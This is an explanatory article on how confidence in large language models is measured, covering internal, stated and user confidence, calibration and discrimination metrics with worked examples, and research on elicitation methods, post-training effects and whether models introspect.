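# Internal, stated and perceived confidence in large language models: measuring and closing the gaps

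## Three kinds of confidence and how the gaps between them are measured

In research on large language models, confidence means the probability that an answer is correct. A model's answer to a person's question involves three such probabilities. Internal confidence is the probability that a researcher can read from the model's computations, regardless of what the model writes. Stated confidence is the certainty expressed in the model's text, as a number ("90% sure") or in words ("I think"). User confidence is how likely the person thinks the answer is to be correct after reading it. The three often differ, and the methods for measuring the differences come from both machine learning and the psychology of human judgement.

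Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, illustrate the problem with an invented multiple-choice question. The model chooses option C, which it gives a probability of 0.46, more than any other option. A person reads the question and the model's explanation and puts the chance that C is right at 0.95. The correct option is A. The example gives no number for the confidence the explanation expresses, but the ordinary explanations in the experiments open with statements like "The answer is [A] Velocity" and give reasons without any sign of doubt. Most readers would take that as near-certainty.

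### Where the numbers come from

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. To write a reply, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For a question with options A to D, a researcher can look up the probabilities of those four letters at the point where the answer is due and rescale them to sum to one. The 0.46 in the example is one of these rescaled probabilities. For free-text answers, researchers can use other methods, such as asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree (sampling consistency). Users of chat products normally don't see any of these figures.

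In pre-training, developers adjust the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which is better at continuing a document than at answering a request. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions and good replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People compare alternative replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and developers then adjust the model to make replies of the preferred kind more probable. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Post-training can change both the token probabilities and the tone of the text, but the two do not necessarily change together.

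Psychologists study the same problem in people under the name metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. A student monitors by noticing before an exam that they haven't learned a chapter, and regulates by rereading it. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no agreed definition of the term for language models and much dispute over whether models have the ability at all. Researchers can measure confidence without settling either question, because they need only a list of answers, a confidence for each, and a record of which were right. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, apply psychologists' measures to models on this basis.

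### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Answers given 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by its size:

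$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers and *B*ₘ is the set of answers in bin *m*. Zero is the best value. The formula ignores the direction of each error, so analysts often also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when the model is overconfident.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, list half a dozen names for it, "metacognitive sensitivity" among them, and the variety still makes the literature hard to search. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, as in the version that *Confidence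 Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(C^{+}>C^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+}=C^{-})$$

*C*⁺ is the confidence in the correct answer and *C*⁻ the confidence in the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The half for ties is easy to overlook, and the formula that Steyvers and colleagues print omits it. It matters in this field because people and models both favour round numbers, which makes ties common. A model that states 90% for every answer scores 0.5 with the half and 0 without it, but a score of 0 should mean that every wrong answer ranked above every right one.

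AUC depends only on how the confidences rank the answers, so halving every confidence leaves AUC unchanged but usually changes ECE. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUC because a model's stated percentages may rank its answers usefully even if their scale is distorted.

The Brier score takes in both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c* in each answer and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

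$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Fleming and Lau break the score into three terms, *O* + *C* − *R*. *O* is accuracy times one minus accuracy, so it depends only on the share of answers that were right. *C*, the calibration term, is the squared distance between confidence and accuracy within each group of answers that share a confidence level. *R*, called resolution, measures how far accuracy in those groups spreads around overall accuracy. Because *R* is subtracted, the score improves when confidence separates answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely to be.

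Faithfulness compares two confidences with each other and leaves the truth out of it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define it for a response made up of *n* assertions as

$$F=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i)-\mathrm{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

where conf is internal confidence, estimated from 20 further answers to the same question, and dec is decisiveness: the probability that a reader would give to the assertion, going by the wording alone. Hedging a firm answer costs as much as failing to hedge a shaky one. In practice a second language model plays the reader. User confidence differs from this in that it comes from actual people, who also bring their own knowledge and respond to things like length.

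A model with high internal confidence can score well on a raw average of *F* merely by always sounding sure, so Yona and colleagues also compute a version that gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence. A model that is always fully decisive scores 0.5 on this version, and the five Gemini and GPT models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when the prompt did not mention uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) treats 0.5 as the baseline for any constant stated confidence, which is too broad. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always states 50% scores 0.75, even though its stated confidence gives the reader no information.

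### Having one without the others

A model that gets six of ten answers right and states 60% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Fleming and Lau describe the opposite case, in which a person gets 60% of a general-knowledge task right and rates every correct answer as 90% likely to be correct and every error as 80% likely. The ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, so AUC is 1, but they average 86% against an accuracy of 60%. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the model Microsoft-Decision-1, which reached an AUC of 0.811 with an ECE of 0.331 on specialist examination questions and case descriptions. A hospital could use those probabilities to decide which answers a doctor should check first, but not as reliable estimates of how likely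 each answer is to be correct.

Faithfulness can diverge from calibration just as easily. If a model returns the same wrong date in 20 samples out of 20, its internal confidence is 1, so stating the date without hedging is completely faithful but misleading. If a model's internal confidence tends to exceed its accuracy, a developer can train it to write more cautiously, which improves calibration but reduces faithfulness. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *MetaFaith* that existing methods for aligning confidence with accuracy can make faithfulness worse.

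Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, measured several of these properties in 30 openly available models. They asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and, on eight classification tasks, compared it with the token probability of the chosen answer. The correlation between the two was slightly higher in instruction-tuned models than in base models (0.17 against 0.12, just short of statistical significance). But the ECE of the stated scores was clearly worse in the tuned models (0.29 against 0.19), which measuring only the correlation would have missed.

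A user deciding whether to act on an answer needs accuracy, and faithfulness helps only as far as the internal confidence is accurate. Sometimes it is very inaccurate. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the small model Gemma-3-4B answered 16% of questions correctly on *MMLU-Pro*, a hard test with ten options per question. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.78, and its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.50. Perfectly faithful text would have removed a good part of the error but still left the reader badly misinformed. Stated confidence had the higher ECE for every main model in that comparison, by between 0.29 and 0.58.

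### Ten answers worked by hand

The table below shows an invented case in which a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its internal confidence is 0.8 on five answers and 0.4 on the other five, while its stated confidence is 0.9 on all ten. The user has no view on the subject and trusts long answers more than short ones.

| Answer | Correct | Internal | Stated | Length | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
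| 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | long | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | long | 0.9 |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | short | 0.7 |
| 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | short | 0.7 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | 0.9 | long | 0.9 |
| 6 | yes | 0.4 | 0.9 | long | 0.9 |
| 7 | yes | 0.4 | 0.9 | short | 0.7 |
| 8 | no | 0.4 | 0.9 | long | 0.9 |
| 9 | no | 0.4 | 0.9 | short | 0.7 |
| 10 | no | 0.4 | 0.9 | short | 0.7 |

For internal confidence, four of the five answers at 0.8 are correct, as are two of the five at 0.4, so confidence equals accuracy in both bins and ECE is 0. AUC compares each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them (four correct answers at 0.8 against three wrong ones at 0.4). Another ten pairs tie and count for half each, so the AUC is 17/24, or about 0.71. If ties counted for nothing, it would be 12/24, or 0.5, and a useful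 signal would look no better than chance.

The stated confidence is 0.9 for every answer, so all the answers fall into a single bin. Their accuracy is 0.6, which gives an ECE of 0.30. All 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

The user gave 0.9 to the five long answers and 0.7 to the five short ones. Three answers in each group are correct, so accuracy is 0.6 in both and the errors are 0.3 and 0.1. Each group contains half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.20. Among the 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the user gave the correct one higher confidence in six, lower confidence in six and equal confidence in twelve, so AUC is again 0.5.

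| Confidence | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Stated | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| User | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The decomposition explains the last column. *O* is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row. Internal confidence has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.04, so its score is 0.20. The stated and user figures have no resolution, and their calibration terms, 0.09 and 0.05 respectively, raise their scores above 0.24. The user does better than the text on ECE and the Brier score only because short answers happened to lower an inflated number, not because of good judgement. The text's raw faithfulness is 0.70 because it differs from internal confidence by 0.1 on half of the answers and by 0.5 on the rest.

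In a paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers and colleagues named the two differences that matter most for users. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error between user confidence and internal confidence, here 0.20 − 0 = 0.20. The discrimination gap is the difference in AUC between the two, here 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21.

### The order of work

Closing these gaps has to start with measuring internal confidence. If its AUC is near 0.5, internal confidence contains no usable signal, and better wording cannot add one. Eliciting stated confidence on the same answers then shows how much of the signal appears in the text. In the ten-answer case, none of it does. The last step is to ask users what they believe, because they may respond to features of the answer unrelated to its expressed certainty.

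Correction comes last, and the kind worth trying depends on the measurements. Subtracting 0.3 from every stated confidence in the example would reduce its ECE to 0 but leave its AUC at 0.5. The user would be less overconfident on average but no better at spotting the four wrong answers. Stating the internal confidences of 0.8 and 0.4 instead would fix both problems. Even then, the user might keep trusting the long answers, and only questioning users again would reveal this.

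## Reading a model's internal confidence

Besides answer-letter probabilities and sampling consistency, researchers have two main ways to read a model's internal confidence. They can show the model its own answer and read the probability it assigns to "true" against "false", a method called P(True). They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as they process text. The choice of method often depends on access, because a service that returns only text allows only repeated sampling.

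| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letters | Token probabilities | One short call | Post-training can push nearly all the probability onto one letter |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One more short call, or several if the prompt includes other sampled answers | Poor calibration unless the prompt contains worked examples |
| Sampling consistency | Text only | Ten or more full answers, plus grouping | An error that recurs every time looks like certainty |
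| Probe | Activations | Almost nothing after training, which needs marked answers | Weaker results on questions unlike the training set |

### Answer letters

Steyvers and colleagues read the log-probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 assigned to their five most likely next tokens. They used the 14,042 test questions of *MMLU*, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects.

Suppose the software returns −0.92 for C, −1.20 for A, −2.30 for B and −2.81 for D. Raising *e* to each power gives 0.399, 0.301, 0.100 and 0.060, which sum to 0.860. The remaining 0.14 is the probability of other tokens, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. Dividing each figure by 0.860 gives 0.46 for C, 0.35 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.07 for D, so the model's answer is C and its internal confidence is 0.46.

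Dividing each letter's probability by the sum for all four gives figures that add up to 1 even if that sum was only 0.05, so it helps to record the sum first. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) used the sum to choose among four prompts for each model, reasoning that a model that puts little probability on the letters has not understood the task.

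Much of the early evidence for the method comes from Anthropic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly always as base models. On a large and varied set of multiple-choice tasks, calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out an option in full instead of giving its letter. Without lettered options, probability would be split between equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

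The normalised figures only measure each listed option relative to the others. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

### P(True)

Most questions don't come with answer options, so Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer the question first. In a new prompt, they then gave it the question and the proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A), normalised over the two letters. Steyvers and colleagues used the same method for the short-answer trivia questions in their experiments.

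With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay close to 0.5. Twenty examples improved its calibration considerably. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer code. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

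Models of every size were better at judging answers sampled from smaller models. A model's own wrong answers are hard for it to reject because it already rated them as plausible.

### Sampling consistency and semantic entropy

Sampling needs no special access to the model, only a temperature above zero. Temperature divides the log-probabilities before the software picks a token, so a high value makes the choices more varied and a value near zero makes the software pick the most likely token. The usual confidence score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one.

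Agreement between answers should be measured by their meaning. Suppose that a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times in ten different wordings. Six of the answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The consistency is 0.6 if the answers are grouped by meaning, but only 0.1 if they are grouped by exact wording, which makes the model appear to be guessing at random.

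Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model or a specialised classifier decides. They then compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. For the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, *H* is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers fell in one group and 2.30 if each fell in its own. Entropy can rank answers by uncertainty, but it is not a probability, so measuring calibration requires the share of the largest group instead.

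Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with ten samples per question on six models and five datasets. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for stronger models.

Grouping answers can go wrong when they differ in detail. One model, asked when a television service was launched, sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Long texts are even harder to group, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split each biography into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions.

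Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a model's internal confidence. If a model would give its most common answer 60% of the time, the share in ten samples has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and fifty samples reduce that to about 7. Sampling a reasoning model repeatedly takes a lot of computation. The ones Müller and colleagues tested wrote an average of 4,194 tokens per response on *GPQA*, a set of expert-level science questions, so ten samples would take about 42,000 tokens per question.

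### Probes

To build a probe, the researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, saves its activations at one point (often the last token), and marks each answer right or wrong. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each activation:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. Scoring a new answer takes only one pass over the list, multiplying each activation by its weight and summing the results. The labels must come from checking whether answers are correct, rather than from the model's stated confidence, because accuracy and stated confidence lie along separate directions in the activations.

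The main weakness of probes is that they transfer poorly to new kinds of question. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues trained for comparison had an average AUC of 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions.

Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem with a more ambitious version. They added an extra output to the network and retrained the whole model to predict, before writing anything, whether it would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". To make the training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and checked them. The largest model reached an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.624 on *GSM8K*, a set of school-level maths word problems. Adding three tasks other than *GSM8K* to the training raised the *GSM8K* figure to 0.752.

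P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

### What post-training does to the signal

Most people use post-trained models, which Kadavath and colleagues examined only briefly. Their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but recomputing the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For example, if a model gives its four options probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, the adjustment lowers the highest to 0.64 and leaves the choice of answer unchanged. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that no such adjustment could fix.

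The best-known example came a year later, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). The base model's answer-letter probabilities on part of *MMLU* were almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training. Both figures count the probabilities of all four options, including the many that are rightly close to zero, so they are lower than they would be for the chosen answers alone.

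GPT-4's answer probabilities were still useful despite an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on medical licensing questions where its chosen option had a probability of about 0.96, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

Müller and colleagues repeated OpenAI's test on openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from five providers. Instruction tuning worsened calibration in most families, though notably not in Mistral's. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter regardless of the question. ECE can still be low despite this failure if the near-constant confidence happens to match the model's overall accuracy.

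*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why base models can be calibrated. Suppose a base model gives one meaning 70% of its probability on each of a set of questions, but that meaning is correct for only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from that meaning would reduce the model's prediction error, and pre-training favours any such adjustment that the network can easily learn. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the network can tell, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models trained to maximise a reward.

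Researchers at Apple measured calibration in more than 650 experiments, with 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family of Mistral-based models, calibration largely survived training on example replies, which still uses next-token prediction, but deteriorated markedly after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Because the kind of post-training matters, a developer's description of a model as "instruction-tuned" isn't enough to tell whether its probabilities are usable.

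### After a long chain of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a long working before it answers. Its answer-letter probability then depends on that working as well as on the question:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

Here *x* is the question, *r* a possible chain of reasoning and *a* an answer. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains conclude that C is right and 40% that A is, and that each chain ends by giving its own conclusion a probability of 0.99. Averaged over all chains, the model gives C a probability of only about 0.60. Repeated sampling estimates this average, while the probability of the final letter in a single chain measures little more than whether the answer follows from the text before it.

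*CALIBER* (2026) makes a related distinction between confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, and confidence stated afterwards, which estimates how likely the particular answer it gave is to be right.

The final letter is sometimes informative, however. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and nearly all the letter probability then went to that option. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options at length. Their letter probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of the base models, or better. The pattern varied more with the provider than with model size. Differences in training are the most likely cause, but the developers have not published enough detail to confirm this.

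Another approach is to average the token probabilities over the whole chain. This works badly because most tokens in a solution are routine, and their high probabilities hide the few doubtful ones. In a chain of 1,000 tokens, 990 at a probability of 0.99 and ten at 0.40 still average 0.98. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that these scores stayed above 0.8 whether the answer was right or wrong, and that calibration got worse at later steps. Part of that trend may come from the method, which labelled every step correct or incorrect according to the final answer.

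In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four sets of maths problems and found average ECEs of 0.33 to 0.42 for whole-chain scores. They reduced the average ECE to 0.13 with a score that ignores the size of the probabilities. It counts the tokens at which the model's predictions strongly disagree with those of a second model run over the same text. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05, so a solution with four of them scores 0.59. The method was tested only on mathematics and needs a second model, but the result suggests that the number of doubtful steps is more informative than the average certainty across all steps.

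Researchers disagree about how well calibrated sampling consistency is after long reasoning. Müller and colleagues tested four methods on long answers and found that only sampling consistency was well calibrated. The other three were stated confidence, P(True) and a score built from token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues found that written-out reasoning made calibration worse on maths problems. Base models became underconfident because the most common answer to the school-level problems was almost always right but often only slightly more frequent than the next. Post-trained models were underconfident on the same problems and overconfident on harder ones.

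The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. Müller and colleagues summarised each method by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, and a model that is underconfident at every level can still have a correlation close to 1. More consistent answers still tend to be more accurate after long reasoning, but a developer should check the percentages against marked answers before showing them to anyone.

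### Consistent and wrong

Token probabilities, P(True) and sampling all measure how strongly a model favours an answer, and a model can strongly favour a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one, and sampling exposes that kind of error. If the model had learned the wrong variant from its training data, all the samples would probably have agreed. P(True) would be unlikely to help, because the same network would be judging the answer.

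Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They also argue that confabulations make up a large part of all errors, because semantic entropy beat a probe that could in principle catch consistent errors too. That inference is weak, because an AUC of 0.687 may only mean that the probe was poor. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites work by Simhi and others that found high-certainty errors across many models and tasks.

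Common misconceptions are an obvious place to look for such errors. Nakkiran and colleagues expect poor calibration on *TruthfulQA*, which tests for these misconceptions, because its questions are not typical of the training text. But the largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested was well calibrated on it when the prompt listed the answer options. A developer therefore has to measure the error rate among high-confidence answers in the domain where people will use the model.

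Suppose a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten on 80 of 100 test questions, and eight of those 80 answers are wrong. No threshold on consistency can remove the eight wrong answers without also removing the 72 correct ones. Catching the wrong answers requires information from outside the model, such as a reference document or a probe trained on answers from the same field that have been marked right or wrong.

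### Whether the signal is self-knowledge

A signal can predict a model's errors without being knowledge the model has about itself. It might reflect only how hard the question looks, which an outsider could also judge.

Kadavath and colleagues tried to test whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects the model's own knowledge or only the question's difficulty. They compared two models with the same design but different training data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only A got right and 0.41 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.48 on the questions only B got right and 0.41 on those only A got right. Question difficulty alone would not produce this pattern, but the differences are small.

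Behavioural tests look at what a model does instead of asking it about itself. Steyvers and Peters compare this indirect evidence with experiments on rats, which wait longer for a reward when they are more likely to have chosen correctly. Liu and colleagues list Ackerman's behavioural tests among the studies suggesting that language models show something like metacognition. They also list several studies that found models far from giving useful confidence judgements.

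Steyvers and Peters point out that one theory of human confidence, like sampling consistency, relies on agreement among candidate answers. But human confidence is usually thought to involve a second-order representation, a separate assessment of the mental state that produced the answer. Language models may not form one unless prompted to.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the sceptical case. They count a report as introspection only if it depends on internal states that nobody could infer from the input and comes from a representation about those states.

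Singh and colleagues then re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two classes according to a model's activations, and the model learned to predict the class of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input were as accurate as the model. When they shuffled the labels that defined the classes, so that the classes no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common class.

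Singh and colleagues also revisited an experiment by Lindsey at Anthropic, in which Claude models could sometimes detect that a researcher had altered their activations. They added a condition that used only the prompt to push a model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in this condition too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than an intervention on their activations.

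Defenders of introspection can reply that Singh and colleagues could not run the Claude model that Lindsey tested, so their result may not apply to it. They can also cite Binder and colleagues, who found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model given the same information. This suggests that a model has some access to itself that outsiders lack. Singh and colleagues accept this, but answer that the model might just be simulating its own response. They also grant that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what a model can do and do not use the stronger definition.

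The same objection applies to behavioural tests such as Ackerman's. A simple rule that declines every question with a low answer probability would pass many of them without representing its own state. A defender of these tests can reply that declining the right questions is the ability that matters in practice.

Singh and colleagues re-examined two experiments that did not concern confidence in answers, so their results give no reason to doubt the calibration and AUC figures for the four methods. Developers of confidence scores can still use their control, which is to train a classifier on the text of the questions alone and compare its AUC with that of the internal signal. If the two AUCs are equal, the signal adds nothing beyond the apparent difficulty of the question, which a developer can estimate without access to the model.

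## Asking a model for a confidence number

Most chat products don't show token probabilities, so the simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. Steyvers and Peters call this explicit elicitation. They think studies disagree about whether models know their own limits partly because some ask for a number while others estimate confidence from token probabilities or sampled answers. The model generates the number token by token, like the rest of its reply, so the number may not match its internal confidence.

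### Five ways to ask

Researchers ask a model for a confidence number in five main ways. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared several of them on factual questions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic and law. The table gives shortened versions of the prompts.

| Request | Prompt in short | Main advantage |
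|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | Give your best guess and the chance that it is right | One call, and it works with any model |
| Number in a second turn | How likely is this answer to be right? | Cannot change the answer |
| Number for every option | Choose an option and give each one a probability | Shows the runner-up |
| Several candidates | Give your four best guesses, each with a probability | Brings in alternatives on open questions |
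| Average over repeats | Any of these, sent five or more times | Picks up disagreement between replies |

A confidence number given with the answer takes almost no extra computation. It also applies to the meaning of the answer, whereas token probabilities depend partly on the wording.

By asking for confidence in a second turn, a developer can get a number for any answer, including one the model gave last week or one a person wrote. But GPT-3.5 became less well calibrated when Tian and colleagues moved the request to a second turn. Its ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on *TriviaQA* and from 0.234 to 0.340 on the science exam questions of *SciQ*. Xiong and colleagues instead put the second request in a new chat session, because people often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Of the prompts they tried, this one gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement over the simple request.

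Asking a model for a probability for every option works only on multiple-choice questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used this method for three of its six tests. In one sample reply, the model gives option B 0.40 and option D 0.38. If it had reported only its 40% confidence in B, readers would not know that D was nearly tied.

Asking for several candidate answers has a similar effect on open questions. Tian and colleagues based this approach on the psychological finding that people are less overconfident when they consider alternatives before judging. On *SciQ*, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.234 with one guess, 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. On *TriviaQA*, where the model was already well calibrated, the extra guesses made little difference. The prompt doesn't allow written reasoning, which can reduce accuracy in mathematics. Xiong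 and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 solved 23% of the school-level problems in *GSM8K* with this prompt and 80% when it reasoned step by step.

Repeating the request brings in sampling consistency. Xiong and colleagues weight each reply by its stated confidence:

$$C(a)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i\,[a_i=a]}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i}$$

Here *M* is the number of replies, *cᵢ* is the confidence stated in reply *i*, and the bracket is 1 if that reply gives answer *a* and 0 otherwise. Suppose three replies name Canberra as Australia's capital, at 90%, 90% and 80%, and two name Sydney, at 80% and 60%. The score for Canberra is 260/400, or 0.65. The plain mean of the five stated numbers is 0.80, which does not reflect the disagreement between replies.

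Most of the benefit seems to come from the agreement between replies. On five datasets, GPT-3.5's stated confidence after one reasoned reply had an average AUC of 0.56, while plain agreement among five replies reached 0.73. In a separate test on GPT-4, weighting by stated confidence beat plain agreement on five of six datasets but lowered the AUC on *GSM8K* from 0.84 to 0.41, so the two methods had the same average AUC across the six. The weighted score also mixes stated confidence with internal confidence, so the plain mean of the stated numbers is better for measuring the gap between them.

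The wording of the request matters too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared prompts with different phrasings and scales, such as 0 to 1 and 0 to 10, and found that stated confidence was not very robust to these changes, though it was steadier in larger models. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, however, telling GPT-3.5 that it was "a cautious GPT" instead of a confident one barely changed its calibration. A calibration figure for one prompt may not hold for another, so developers should test with the same wording they will use in the product.

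### Stated numbers against token probabilities

The two 2023 studies seem to disagree about whether stated or internal confidence is better. Tian and colleagues found that stated numbers were usually better calibrated in models trained with human feedback, often with about half the ECE. On *TriviaQA*, for example, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for internal confidence. Xiong and colleagues found that token probabilities did better in GPT-3, with an AUC of 0.605 against 0.522 for stated numbers.

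Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Tian and colleagues based their main claim on calibration, and Xiong and colleagues on discrimination. Tian and colleagues also report a figure called AUC, but it is a different quantity, the accuracy of the most confident answers averaged over every possible cut-off, so it also rises with the model's overall accuracy. Even on that measure, stated confidence had no clear advantage. On *TriviaQA*, GPT-4 scored 0.937 with stated confidence and 0.950 with internal confidence; on *SciQ*, it scored 0.843 with stated and 0.820 with internal.

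The studies also compared stated confidence with different measures. Tian and colleagues used consistency across ten sampled answers per question, because many of the services they queried did not return token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues used token probabilities, but only from GPT-3, an older model than those in the other study. Tian and colleagues tested factual recall and left open whether their result would hold for reasoning.

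Both findings can hold for the same model and the same questions. On professional law questions, GPT-3's stated confidence had a slightly better ECE than the probability of its answer token (0.42 against 0.43) but a worse AUC (0.50 against 0.61).

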